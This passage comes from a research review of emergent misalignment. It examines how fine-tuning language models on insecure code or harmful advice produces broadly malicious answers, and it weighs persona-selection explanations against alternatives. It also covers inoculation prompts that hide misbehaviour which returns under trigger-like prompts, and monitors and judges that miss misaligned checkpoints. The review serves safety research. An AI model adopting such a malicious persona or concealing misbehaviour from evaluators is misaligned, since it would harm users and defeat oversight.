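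The activations also changed differently. Drake and Eberstadt measured each model's drift, the change in its average activations on a fixed set of texts, and compared it with their misalignment direction, which they call the persona direction. The cosine between the two was +0.17 at rank 1, +0.11 at rank 32, +0.05 at rank 64 and −0.10 under full fine-tuning, so the fully fine-tuned model had moved slightly away from the persona.

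These cosines are small. The square of 0.17 is about 0.03, so about 3% of the rank-one drift, measured by squared length, lies along the persona direction, and the rest is orthogonal to it. The drift was also longer under full fine-tuning, about 154 units against 88 at rank 1. Multiplying length by cosine gives a movement along the persona direction of roughly +15 units at rank 1 and −16 under full fine-tuning. These are similar in size only because full fine-tuning changed the activations more overall.

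Drake and Eberstadt base their view of the persona as a shortcut on this contrast. In their view, a low-rank adapter has too little capacity to learn a dedicated solution for writing insecure code, so it uses a persona that happens to write such code, while full fine-tuning can learn the narrow solution.

They looked for signs that full fine-tuning had first strengthened the persona and later suppressed it. Misalignment never exceeded 0.75% at any checkpoint, including the earliest, when most answers were still prose. They also broke the finished weight change $\Delta W$ of each matrix into rank-one pieces, ordered by size,

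$$\Delta W = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^{\top} + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^{\top} + \dots, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots,$$

and kept only the first $R$ pieces. If later, smaller pieces had been hiding a strengthened persona, removing them should have revealed a positive cosine. It was −0.12 with one piece and −0.08 with the whole update.

This is good evidence that full fine-tuning never went through the persona. It is weaker evidence for a dedicated insecure-code solution, because full fine-tuning on secure code gave similar results. At the end of training, insecure code made up 10.8% of one measured sample in the insecure run and 9.7% in the secure run, and the mean security scores were 32 and 37, respectively. The secure run also moved away from the persona. Over four seeds, the average cosine was −0.073 for insecure code and −0.065 for secure code, and this difference is well within the variation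 between seeds. So the reversal seems to come from full fine-tuning on any kind of code, and the model may have avoided broad misalignment partly because it learned little about insecurity.

Drake and Eberstadt also tested whether full fine-tuning avoids the persona because its weight changes are so large. They added a penalty for moving far from the original weights. Misalignment stayed between 0.1% and 1.1% at every penalty strength, so smaller updates did not bring the persona back. However, the stronger penalties also stopped the model from writing insecure code at all, so it had no narrow behavior to generalize from.

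### Bad medical advice and the "distance and capacity" account

Full fine-tuning doesn't generally prevent emergent misalignment. When Drake and Eberstadt fully fine-tuned the same 32-billion-parameter model on bad medical advice, 22.1% of all answers were misaligned, compared with 1.0% after training on good medical advice. Starting from the base model gave almost the same rates.

An obvious explanation is that bad medical advice is openly harmful, while insecure code looks harmless. To test this, Drake and Eberstadt had the replies in each dataset rated for how explicit their harm was. They also measured how steeply the training loss changes along the persona direction in each finished model.

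| Dataset, full fine-tuning | Explicitness of harm | Slope of the loss along the persona direction | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 38.1 | 0.004 | 0.1% |
| Bad medical advice | 48.0 | 0.150 | 21.7% |
| Risky financial advice | 53.1 | 0.130 | 13.9% |
| Extreme sports | 66.1 | 0.106 | 6.4% |

Explicitness doesn't predict the rate of misalignment, since the most explicit dataset produced the least misalignment of the three kinds of advice. The slopes follow the rates exactly, but Drake and Eberstadt measured the slopes after training, so this doesn't yet show that anyone could predict misalignment from a dataset before training. Becoming misaligned may itself make a model rely more on the persona direction.

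The weight changes also differ in structure. Keeping only the largest components of the medical update restored part of the misalignment, and the rate rose steadily as more components were added, until it approached the full update's rate. The change that causes misalignment is therefore spread over many directions in the weights. For the insecure-code update, the same procedure never produced more than about 1.5% misalignment, and secure code produced a similar increase.

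Drake and Eberstadt explain these results with an account they call "representational distance × capacity". Distance means how far the natural solution to the training task lies from the region where the model is broadly misaligned. For insecure code, that solution is far away. A method with plenty of capacity can reach it, but a low-rank adapter solves the task by using the persona, which requires less capacity. For bad medical advice, the natural solution is close to the misaligned region, so learning it makes the model broadly misaligned whatever the method.

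The account is mostly an inference from the failure of other explanations. Drake and Eberstadt's direct measure of distance barely separates medical advice from code, with a 95% interval from 0.0002 to 0.036, and they recommend treating distance as an intuition and the loss measurements as the evidence. The loss measurements also have a problem, because in the chat model before training, moving towards the persona reduces the loss on both insecure code (slope −0.52) and secure code (slope −0.37). If the persona were attractive mainly because it writes insecure code, it should help much less with secure code.

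The hardest case for the account is GPT-4o, which became broadly misaligned after full fine-tuning on insecure code in OpenAI's study. Drake and Eberstadt hypothesize that code lies closer to the misaligned region in GPT-4o than in Qwen. This is possible, but nobody outside OpenAI can measure it, and if the distance can differ between models without an independent measurement, the account can fit almost any result. Their own runs on Gemma-2-27B further complicate the account. That model learned to write about twice as much insecure code as its control, yet only 1.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 0.5% for the control.

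They include a prediction about low-rank training on bad medical advice that they had not tested. Others have in effect tested it on smaller models, where rank-one adapters trained on such advice produce broad misalignment. This result fits the account, but it would also be expected if bad medical advice were simply a dataset that strongly induces misalignment.

### Drift towards the base model or towards a persona

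The same models can be used to test selection against erosion. Drake and Eberstadt measured erosion along the average difference between the chat and base models' activations, which is the direction a model would move in if it returned to its base version. This direction is nearly perpendicular to the persona direction, so a model can move along one while barely moving along the other.

The movements below come from one run each, in activation units, and the misalignment rates are averages over several runs.

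| Training of the chat model | Movement towards the base model | Cosine with the persona direction | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-32 adapters, insecure code | 58.8 | +0.11 | 3.41% |
| Rank-32 adapters, secure code | 62.2 | 0.00 | about 0.1% |
| Full fine-tuning, insecure code | 123.1 | −0.10 | 0.34% |
| Full fine-tuning, secure code | 117.2 | −0.05 | about 0.2% |

All four models drifted towards the base model, possibly because Drake and Eberstadt trained on plain text without the chat format. The cosine between each drift and the direction of the base model was between 0.75 and 0.80, so that direction accounted for more than half of the drift's squared length. Full fine-tuning moved the model about twice as far as the adapters did, yet produced almost no misalignment. Only low-rank training on insecure code moved the model towards the persona, and only that training made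 it noticeably misaligned.

The results for the base model are even harder to explain as erosion back to a base state, because this model started in that state. Low-rank training on insecure code moved it slightly towards the chat model, with a cosine of +0.24, and it still became misaligned.

Drake and Eberstadt computed the persona direction from the answers of misaligned low-rank models, which weakens the test because it partly compares those models with themselves. Still, the movement recurred in all five seeds, and training on secure code produced almost none. The result is strong evidence against erosion as a sufficient cause. It is weaker evidence against the by-product account, in which training also shifts the activations towards those of misaligned answers but no character underlies the shift.

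### Moving the direction between models and removing it

Drake and Eberstadt tested whether the persona direction causes misalignment by taking it from one fine-tuned model and adding it to the activations of another that shared only its pretraining. They did this with directions from three training runs. The recipient models gave misaligned answers in 2.83% of samples on average, compared with about 1.1% with random directions of equal length. The misaligned answers were spread over all eight questions.

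The effect is small, roughly 23 answers in 800 against 9, but larger samples of 2,000 answers make it more convincing: the rate was 3.55% with the persona direction, 0.90% with a random direction, and 0.55% with nothing added. A sentiment direction, which also separates two kinds of text, gave 0.38% in a smaller sample. This last control is valuable because a sentiment direction, unlike a random one, corresponds to something the model represents.

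The removal test used the fully fine-tuned medical model because full fine-tuning on insecure code had produced almost no misalignment to remove. Removing the medical model's own direction in the most effective layers cut misalignment from 21.4% to 9.8%. Removing it in every layer cut the rate to 3.1% but made the answers less coherent.

Drake and Eberstadt conclude that the persona is sufficient and partly necessary for misalignment. However, they tested sufficiency by transplanting directions from insecure code, and necessity by removing a direction from medical advice. These directions overlap only a little, and removing the code direction did not eliminate the medical model's misalignment. The results are evidence that one direction can cause misalignment and that another contributes to it, but not that a single persona does both.

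The direction can also be detected before post-training. A classifier using the base model's activations separated misaligned from aligned answers with an AUROC of about 0.89 (0.84 to 0.93 across four seeds). With shuffled labels, it did no better than chance. This supports the selection account's claim that the structure exists before post-training. But a model that predicts text well has to distinguish malicious advice from ordinary advice, whether or not it uses that distinction to represent an author. Drake and Eberstadt also don't claim that the direction comes purely from human text, since the pretraining data may include answers written by other chat models.

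Their evidence on whether a base model can express the persona is inconsistent. They report that steering a base model along the persona direction mainly makes it incoherent, and infer that the base model represents the persona but needs post-training to express it. But in their breakdown of the transplant results, the base model gave 71 misaligned answers out of 2,000. In a later test with recalibrated steering strengths, the base model again became misaligned, while two instruction-tuned models resisted. A model's ability to express the persona may therefore depend more on the steering strength and the source of the direction than on post-training.

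### Steering away from the persona during training

When Drake and Eberstadt pushed their 7-billion-parameter model away from the persona during full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, the average misalignment rate rose from 24.2% to 49.7%. They report three runs per condition, not one as Nadaf describes, and the increase was between 23 and 27 percentage points in every run, so the size of the effect is fairly well established for this model.

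Drake and Eberstadt think the weights learn to offset the push, and that the excess remains once the push stops. If so, a stronger push should do more harm, and it did. In one run, the rate was 24.0% without steering, 37.8% at strength 2 and 51.2% at strength 4. Pushing along a random direction left the rate between 15.5% and 19.4%, below the unsteered rate in each run. Training may have compensated there too, but an excess along a random direction is unlikely to make the answers malicious.

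Drake and Eberstadt also steered the model towards the persona while fully fine-tuning it on insecure code, and it did not become misaligned. They take this to show that movement along one direction can't cause broad misalignment and that the structure of the weight change matters. But compensation would produce the same result. If steering already supplies the persona during training, fine-tuning changes the weights less to produce it, and the model lacks the persona when the steering stops. Runjin Chen and colleagues used this effect deliberately in 2025, adding a trait's direction during fine-tuning to keep the model from acquiring the trait.

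Drake and Eberstadt suggest that removing the direction works for insecure code but can backfire for openly harmful data. The kind of intervention seems to explain this difference better than the kind of data does. Nadaf blocked his persona subspace while training on risky financial advice, which is also openly harmful, and misalignment disappeared. He used projection, which the weights can't offset in this way.

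### Prompts that make the bad behaviour expected

Changing the training prompts is an easier way to limit the misalignment. In inoculation prompting, which Daniel Tan and colleagues and Nevan Wichers and colleagues introduced in 2025, developers add an instruction that requests or explains the bad behaviour during training, then remove it after training. Drake and Eberstadt presented the insecure code as a legitimate security exercise that the user had asked for, much like the educational control in the original study.

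With rank-32 adapters, this reduced the misalignment rate from 4.75% to 0.0% in the chat model and from 4.3% to 1.0% in the base model. Movement along the persona direction also fell almost to zero. The selection account predicts this, because a requested exercise is weak evidence of the writer's character. In Drake and Eberstadt's terms, the persona no longer helps reduce the loss.

The intervention is called selective because the share of coherent code rose from 65% to 87%. But the insecure share of that code fell from 27.8% to 9.7%, so without the prompt the model also showed much less of the narrow behaviour. It may have learned to write insecure code only when a user asks for it, in which case the bad behaviour is still there but depends on the prompt.

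Nadaf examined the same idea at the very first step of training. He computed how this step would change his margin, which rises as the model comes to prefer misaligned answers over aligned ones. Adam, the usual optimiser, first moves every trainable number by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. For a dataset $D$ with training loss $L_D$, the effect on the margin $\mathcal{M}$ is approximately proportional to

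$$R_1[D] = \nabla \mathcal{M}\cdot\left(-\operatorname{sign}\nabla L_D\right).$$

A positive value means that the first step pushes the model towards misaligned answers. Compared with a scrambled prompt of the same length, the inoculation prompt lowered this value by 1.48 million (95% interval 1.23 to 1.73 million). The figure is large because it adds up the effect of moving millions of weights by one unit each, whereas a real step moves them by a tiny fraction of that. The scrambled prompt alone had about a tenth of the effect, so the meaning of the words evidently matters as well as how many there are.

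This shows that the prompt changes the direction of training before the weights have changed, as one would expect if the model already represents what the prompt implies. But the first step poorly predicts where training ends. A first step on harmless chat also pushes towards misaligned answers, and slightly more directly than one on insecure code. The complete weight changes of the published misaligned models push the margin five to seven times less than a first step on insecure code. Nadaf did not train a model to the end with the inoculation prompt, so the result does not confirm that the prompt prevents misalignment in his model.

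Other studies suggest that inoculation partly hides the misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that models trained with inoculation can look aligned on standard questions and still misbehave when a prompt resembles the training context. Mixing in harmless data, or training on it afterwards, had the same limitation. According to *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), prompts bring the behaviour back most strongly when their activations are closest to those of the inoculation prompt. Similarity in activations predicted this better than similarity in wording.

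A prompt can bring the bad behaviour back without having the same meaning as the trigger. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tied the behaviour to a newly invented token instead of an ordinary instruction. Synonyms of the token often brought the behaviour back, and so did prompts that negated the instruction, though the effect's strength varied widely between seeds. None of the prompts had this effect before the fine-tuning on risky advice.

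These leaks complicate the Bayesian reading. If the inoculation prompt had fully explained the bad examples, they would have given no evidence of a worse assistant, and training would have left no misaligned behavior for later prompts to trigger. A weaker version of persona selection can account for the leaks if the model learned which character to play in which context. But the results with negated prompts fit better with a learned association between a region of activations and a way of answering, which requires no inference about anyone's intentions.

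### From rank-one adapters to ordinary post-training

Ordinary post-training may change every weight, mixes many kinds of data and often uses reinforcement learning. For openly harmful advice, the main behavioural result seen with adapters also appears with full fine-tuning. Nghiem and colleagues fully fine-tuned their four models on risky financial advice and on subtle misinformation, with three seeds each, and all 24 runs produced misalignment rates between 17% and 37%. On the misinformation, Qwen2.5-7B's rate was 12–18% with rank-16 adapters and 28–34% with full fine-tuning. Tests with small adapters can therefore understate misalignment for some data, although they overstate it for insecure code on Qwen2.5-32B.

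The internal measurements carry over less well to full fine-tuning. Nghiem and colleagues tracked how training moved each model along seven directions, such as honesty and power-seeking, and built a monitor that uses these movements to predict misalignment. The monitor missed 1.8% of the dangerous checkpoints trained with adapters, but about 22% of those from full fine-tuning of the same models. Both methods moved the models in much the same direction, but the drift levelled off after about 10 steps under full fine-tuning and kept growing until about step 60 with adapters. The match in direction is not very informative, because harmless maths training also moved the Llama and Gemma models the same way.

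Inoculation has at least been tested in conditions closer to practice. *Conditional misalignment* cites a 75–90% reduction in emergent misalignment during production reinforcement learning at Anthropic, which has begun using the technique to train Claude. The paper also cites evidence that standard tests can miss misalignment. After safety training on chat-like prompts, misalignment fell to zero on similar prompts, but up to 70% of it remained on tasks where the model acts as an agent.

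A rank-one result shows that a very small change to one matrix can be enough to cause broad misalignment, but not that larger training runs make the same change. An adapter trained on bad medical advice can produce broad misalignment in a 14-billion-parameter model by writing a single direction at a single layer. When Drake and Eberstadt fully fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on the same dataset, they had to keep many directions of the weight change to recover the full effect. The two models may still rely on the same persona in later layers, but the size of the adapter is not evidence that they do.

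## Objections from measurement: response length, training phases and the framing control

If harmful fine-tuning switches a model from one ready-made character to another, a little good data should switch it back, and the intent implied by the examples should matter more than their content. The switch might also appear as a sudden change during training. Researchers have reported all three effects, and people often read them as signs of persona selection. Rao and colleagues' repeated training on good and bad advice, along with some of Nadaf's measurements, makes each sign less convincing.

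### How quickly good data restores alignment

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 insecure-code examples and trained it further on correct data. After 35 steps on secure code, 0.1% of its answers were misaligned, which they attribute to one ambiguous answer. After 35 steps on correct health advice, which is unrelated to the original training, the rate was 0.5%. They give the amount of correct data as 120 examples in one place and 200 in another, while 35 steps of four examples each would be 140. All three figures are a small fraction of the original 6,000.

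After 180 steps of retraining, every kind of misbehaviour had declined on a wider set of tests, but some were still above their original level. The model retrained on health advice also wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that data from another field mainly suppresses the broad misbehaviour, whereas data from the same field does more to reverse the training. They retrained only one misaligned model, so the finding needs to be replicated.

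Such a fast recovery is a problem for the strictly Bayesian version of persona selection. In the earlier example with invented numbers, each vulnerable reply multiplies the odds of malicious against careless by 1.8. By the same reasoning, each secure reply divides them by $0.5/0.1 = 5$. The careless programmer starts out nine times as probable, so after 6,000 vulnerable examples the number of secure ones needed to make the odds even again is

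$$\frac{6000\ln 1.8 - \ln 9}{\ln 5} \approx 2{,}190.$$

Other probabilities would change this number, but 140 secure examples could outweigh 6,000 insecure ones only if each secure example carried far more evidence. An explanation based on gradient descent doesn't need this assumption, because recent examples can overwrite the effect of earlier ones whether or not the model represents characters.

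Behaviour can also recover while the weights barely change. As Cao and colleagues increased their steering strength, misaligned answers appeared abruptly, so slightly weakening an adapter's effect could make the model look aligned even though the adapter keeps nearly everything it learned.

### The bad-good-bad experiment

Rao and colleagues tested whether earlier misalignment leaves a trace that affects later training. They had GPT-4o write a safe answer to each of the financial questions behind the 6,000 risky answers. They then trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the risky answers, then the safe ones, then the risky ones again. Other runs used the order safe, risky, safe. They did this with a single rank-one adapter and with rank-32 adapters throughout the model. GPT-4o-mini scored 50 answers to each of the eight original questions.

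In the first risky phase, the misalignment rate soon jumped. In the safe phase, it fell sharply within five steps, or 40 examples. In the second risky phase, the model stayed aligned, as though the safe data had made it immune. The rank-32 adapters gave similar results. The figure of 40 examples is uncertain because the paper also describes scoring only every 25th checkpoint, which is too infrequent to time a change to within five steps.

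Rao and colleagues then noticed that GPT-4o's safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. They adjusted each safe answer to have about as many tokens as its risky counterpart and repeated the training. This time, the second risky phase made the re-aligned model misaligned again. They saw similar trends with bad medical advice.

According to the abstract, the rapid re-alignment largely disappeared once response length was controlled for. But according to the body of the paper, the misalignment rate still fell in the safe phase, while the resistance to renewed misalignment disappeared. Nadaf reads the result the same way and notes that the paper reports no numerical misalignment rates, repeated seeds or error bars. Re-alignment may have been slower after the length correction, which would partly reconcile the abstract with the body, but the paper doesn't quantify any slowdown.

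The experiment does not explain why length had this effect. The long safe answers may have taught the model a wordy, cautious style that it kept on unrelated questions even after a second round of short risky answers. Or the judge may have given higher scores to long answers with many caveats, in which case the scoring produced some of the apparent immunity. Neither explanation easily fits the result from the opposite order, in which the rank-32 model saw the safe answers first and still became misaligned in the risky phase, with a misalignment rate that fluctuated more.

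Response length may affect a second finding. The gradients were smaller in the safe phase than in the risky ones, which Rao and colleagues take as a possible sign that the model resists misalignment. But averaging the training error over more tokens also tends to give a smaller gradient, so if they measured the gradients before shortening the safe answers, the difference may be due to length instead of resistance.

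After the correction, the model moves from misaligned to aligned and back. This is consistent with the persona selection hypothesis, under which both characters remain in the model, but any small, reversible change to the weights would produce the same pattern.

### Sudden turns in the adapter's path

Turner and colleagues reported that a rank-one adapter turns sharply during training, at about the time the model's behaviour changes. Rao and colleagues looked for such turns with the same measure. If $v_t$ is the adapter's vector at step $t$, the measure compares the way back to its position five steps earlier with the way forward to its position five steps later:

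$$s_t = \cos\left(v_{t-5}-v_t,\; v_{t+5}-v_t\right).$$

The value is $-1$ on a straight path, because the two positions lie on opposite sides of $v_t$. It is 0 for a right-angled turn and $+1$ if the adapter reverses and retraces its path. Rao and colleagues left out steps where the adapter had moved less than 0.0035, because noise would dominate there.

A high value need not mean that the adapter has found a new direction. Suppose it has settled at a point $m$ and only jitters around it, so that $v_t = m + \varepsilon_t$ with independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in each coordinate. The two differences share the term $-\varepsilon_t$, and with thousands of coordinates their cosine is close to

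$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\sqrt{2\sigma^2}\,\sqrt{2\sigma^2}} = \frac{1}{2}.$$

The value therefore rises from $-1$ to about $+0.5$ when an adapter simply stops making progress. Real training noise isn't independent from step to step, but a peak is still hard to interpret without a comparison run on harmless data, which the paper doesn't provide.

With the rank-one adapter, the measure spiked near step 200 of the first risky phase but not in the later safe and risky phases. In those later phases, it rose and fell in waves that grew from phase to phase, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. Rao and colleagues conclude that the turn has no consistent connection with behaviour.

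The evidence does not fully support that conclusion. The misalignment scores cited for comparison come from the rank-32 run, while the spike comes from the rank-one run, though this mismatch may be an error in the text. In the safe phase, behaviour changed within about five steps of the switch in data, which is too fast to resolve with a measure that spans ten steps. If the curves come from the training with long safe answers, the model never became misaligned again in the third phase, so there was no behavioural change that a turn could have accompanied.

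A smooth change inside the model can also look sudden because the misalignment rate counts only answers that score below 30. If most scores fall from just above 30 to just below it, the rate jumps although the answers are only slightly worse. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) used average scores instead and found a more gradual relation between training loss and alignment. The team trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with various learning schedules. Runs with a lower training loss generally gave less aligned answers, with a correlation of 0.83 on 24 questions from the original study.

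The order in which a model learns things is more informative than a turn. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that models learn the narrow task before they become misaligned, so stopping training early can preserve the skill without the broad misbehaviour. This fits poorly with the idea that a persona is the shortcut by which a small adapter learns the task, because the shortcut should come first. It fits better with the Bayesian example, in which vulnerable code at first favours the careless programmer and later the malicious one. Only 2 of the 12 open models became misaligned consistently across seeds.

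### The first training step and the framing control

The best behavioural evidence that a model infers something about the author is the original framing control, in which training on the same insecure code caused little misalignment when users had requested the code for a legitimate purpose. Nadaf looked for this effect in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, using 64 examples from each dataset. He estimated how strongly the first training step would raise the model's preference for misaligned answers, as he also did for the inoculation prompt.

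The first step on insecure code pushed harder towards the misaligned answers than the first step on the educational version, which contains the same code. The difference was positive for 69% of the 75 test questions and is very unlikely to be due to chance. But it was only about 7% as large as the push the two datasets shared. The cosines below compare each first step with the direction that would raise the preference for the misaligned answers fastest.

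| Data used for the first step | Cosine |
|---|---|
| The misaligned test answers themselves | 0.0734 |
| Insecure code no longer matched to its requests | 0.0317 |
| Harmless chat | 0.0235 |
| Insecure code | 0.0194 |
| Secure code | 0.0184 |
| Insecure code with the educational framing | 0.0179 |
| Random direction | 0.000003 |

Harmless chat pushes the model more strongly towards misaligned answers than insecure code does, and the difference is almost three times the effect of the framing. Mismatching the code and the requests has an even larger effect. Almost any real text seems to move the model this way at first, and Nadaf could not establish why. The framing therefore changes the direction of training slightly, as the persona selection hypothesis predicts, but something unrelated to intent accounts for most of the push towards misaligned answers.

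He then trained the model on each dataset with three seeds. After 375 steps, the preference for misaligned answers had risen by an average of 39.5 nats with insecure code and 35.0 nats with the educational version. Nearly all of the rise happened in the first 20 steps. The first-step measurement predicted fairly well which questions would show the largest shifts (correlations of 0.77 to 0.80), but the measurement for one dataset predicted shifts under the other almost equally well, so it mostly identifies questions on which the model's preference shifts easily.

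The models' written answers did not follow the expected order. On the eight original questions, 1.8% to 5.2% of answers were misaligned after training on insecure code (7 to 21 of 400 answers per model), compared with 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the educational version (18 to 32 of 400). Three of the eight questions produced no misaligned answers from any model, and one question dominated the results for every model. The reversal could therefore depend on a few unusual questions, but there is no sign of the large reduction that the educational framing produced in GPT-4o.

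Nadaf mentions a study of open models by Dickson (2025) in which insecure code caused more misalignment than the educational version did, but the educational version still caused more than no fine-tuning.

These results weaken the claim that a model becomes misaligned because it infers bad intent. They matter because they concern Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the model in which a single rank-one adapter causes broad misalignment and in which Nadaf blocked and injected his persona subspace. Bad advice makes this model strongly misaligned, yet the only test of whether it distinguishes harmful intent from harmful content used insecure code, which hardly affects it. A framing control with advice would be much more informative. Researchers could keep the bad medical answers and change the questions so that a teacher asks for examples of dangerous mistakes. If the misalignment rate stayed near 20%, it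 would be hard to maintain that inferred intent causes the misbehaviour to spread in this model.

Harmless data can have a lasting effect as well. Zhang and colleagues trained models on human answers to chemistry questions from a public website, using either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answers. Both datasets caused broad misalignment, though the downvoted answers caused more. People presumably upvote chemistry answers because they are correct and useful, so it is hard to see why a model would infer a malicious author from the upvoted ones.

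### Overlap between training and test prompts

Zhang and colleagues suggest another reason why narrow fine-tuning affects a model's behavior more broadly. Fine-tuning changes how the model responds to the training prompts, and the training replies determine what that change is. The change carries over to a new prompt to the extent that the model represents that prompt and the training prompts similarly.

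They tested this with two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models and low-rank adapters. Before fine-tuning, they found the 128 directions along which the activations of the training prompts vary most. For each test prompt with activation $h$, they computed the share of its length that lies in those directions,

$$f = \frac{\lVert P(h-\mu)\rVert}{\lVert h-\mu\rVert},$$

where $\mu$ is the average for the training prompts and $P$ projects onto the 128 directions. After fine-tuning, they checked how well the main shifts in the training prompts' activations could reproduce the shift in each test prompt's activations.

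Test prompts with more overlap did shift in more similar ways. When calculated from the last token of each prompt at layer 32, overlap accounted for 84% of the variation in how similar the shifts were, averaged over three combinations of model, training data and test questions. At layer 64, the last layer, it accounted for 26%. Averaging over all prompt tokens instead gave 25% at layer 32 and 18% at layer 64. Overlap with 128 random directions accounted for at most 9%.

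The random control is easy to beat. In 5,120 dimensions, 128 random directions capture roughly $\sqrt{128/5120} \approx 16\%$ of the length of almost any vector, so the overlap hardly varies from prompt to prompt and can't predict much. The main activation directions from an unrelated set of prompts would be a better comparison, since a few directions dominate the activations of nearly all text.

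For a rank-one adapter, some dependence on overlap follows from the arithmetic. Under plain gradient descent, every update to the vector $a$ is a multiple of some training input $x_i$, so after training

$$a\cdot x = a_0\cdot x + \sum_i c_i\,(x_i\cdot x),$$

where $a_0$ is the random starting value and the $c_i$ are numbers set by training. Apart from the starting value, the adapter's push on a new input depends entirely on that input's dot products with the training inputs. (The Adam optimiser rescales each entry, so the formula is only approximate in practice, and the training inputs include the tokens of the replies.) A rank-one adapter can therefore spread misbehaviour to unrelated questions if the frozen layers represent those questions and the training conversations in partly similar ways.

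Prompt overlap could also explain the result of the framing control. The educational version changes the requests, so its prompts may have less in common with ordinary questions. The bad behaviour would then spread less even if the model inferred nothing about intent. Measuring the overlap for both versions would test this, but Zhang and colleagues don't report that comparison.

The main gap in Zhang and colleagues' evidence is that they predict shifts in activations, which need not be harmful. In a separate test, they predicted the alignment scores of the fine-tuned model's answers from how strongly each test prompt's activation before fine-tuning pointed along 150 random directions. They report that these measurements explained 22% to 52% of the variation in scores between questions. Some property of a question therefore helps determine how badly a fine-tuned model will answer it, but the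 test can't show that overlap with the training prompts is responsible, because the predictor did not use those prompts.

### Errors of judge models

Most of these disputes depend on scores from a judge model. Nadaf examined his judge, a compressed version of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, more closely than most researchers do. Its scores are coarse, which matters most near the cut-off for misalignment. Among 2,100 answers from misaligned models, more than four fifths got an alignment score of exactly 20, which counts as misaligned, or exactly 30, which does not.

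The judge's instructions may influence its scores. Rao and colleagues' prompt opens with the experimenter's worry that the model might be harmful and stresses that "we do not miss any harmful cases", which could lower the scores of doubtful answers. The coherence prompt, which *Conditional misalignment* also prints, defines a score of 50 as an answer that is a bit confused and rambling, so the usual threshold admits answers that the judge rates as barely coherent.

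Nadaf found another possible error before it affected his results. Some researchers compute a score from the probabilities of the judge's next token, which works only if each number is a single token. His judge writes numbers one digit at a time, so with this method a coherence score of 85 would have been read as 8. Every answer would have fallen below the coherence threshold, and the misalignment rate would have come out as zero without any error message.

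A judge can also count narrow misbehaviour as broad. When a model trained on bad financial advice gives more of it, it has merely learned its task. In one of Nadaf's experiments, excluding answers on the training topic reduced the misalignment rate from 33.7% to 22.6%. Studies that include such answers may overstate how far the behaviour has spread, especially on questions about making money quickly.

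Wang and colleagues read a sample of the highest-scoring answers from each model they called misaligned and confirmed that most were misaligned. This guards against false positives but not missed cases. Nadaf tested his judge on reference answers before using it, and it gave the misaligned one 0 and the aligned one 95. This shows that the judge can recognise clear cases, but the disputed results depend on small differences between borderline answers.

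Eight questions are too few to support conclusions about small differences between training methods, even with many sampled answers to each. Among Zhang and colleagues' runs with different learning schedules, a run with lower training loss sometimes scored better than one with higher loss, which might have meant that it had found a narrower solution. The largest such advantage was 17 points out of 100 on 24 questions with 100 answers each, but only about 4 points or less on 200 or more questions.

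A character consists of traits that stay consistent across many answers, so even a perfect judge of single answers would not detect one. Nadaf's misaligned models gave no misaligned answers on 25 of 83 questions and gave them almost half the time on some others. This variation doesn't rule out a single character, because some questions offer more opportunity for malice than others. But the average rate would be the same whether the model had one consistently malicious character or several unrelated bad habits.

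### Replies open to defenders of selection

A defender of the persona selection hypothesis can point out that Rao and colleagues reproduced emergent misalignment. The length difference was in the safe answers they generated themselves, not in the risky dataset that causes the misalignment. Correcting it made the model's vulnerability more persistent, since safe training no longer protected it. Nadaf adds that his blocking and injection tests change the model's internal representations, while neither of Rao and colleagues' main objections involves doing so. His tests used the same training data for the persona subspace and a random subspace, so an artefact of the data should have affected both. Blocking may still have made the model's answers look better to the judge for some other reason, although they also became more coherent.

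The absence of a sharp turn barely weakens the persona selection hypothesis, because the hypothesis doesn't require a sudden change. A model could gradually shift weight from one character to another, with misaligned answers appearing only near the end. For the same reason, a sharp turn is no evidence for persona selection when researchers do find one.

Defenders of the hypothesis can answer the framing control by arguing that only a capable model can infer intent from a request. The control worked in GPT-4o, and a similar prompt nearly eliminated misalignment in Drake and Eberstadt's 32-billion-parameter chat model. Nadaf still favours the view that the model infers an author. He attributes the small difference at the first step to intent, in addition to a general drift that any fine-tuning causes. This is a reasonable reading of his gradients, but it implies that most of the measured movement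 has nothing to do with character.

The persona selection hypothesis can accommodate prompt overlap more easily, because overlap concerns where a change spreads, not what the change is. Fine-tuning could strengthen a malicious character that then appears mostly in answer to prompts resembling the training data. To separate the two ideas, one could train on bad advice using prompts with high or low overlap with the test questions, with both a hostile and an innocent framing at each level of overlap. If overlap alone controlled the misalignment rate, the author the model infers from the data would not help explain it. An effect of framing at equal overlap and equal reply length would be evidence for persona selection that the original control doesn't provide.
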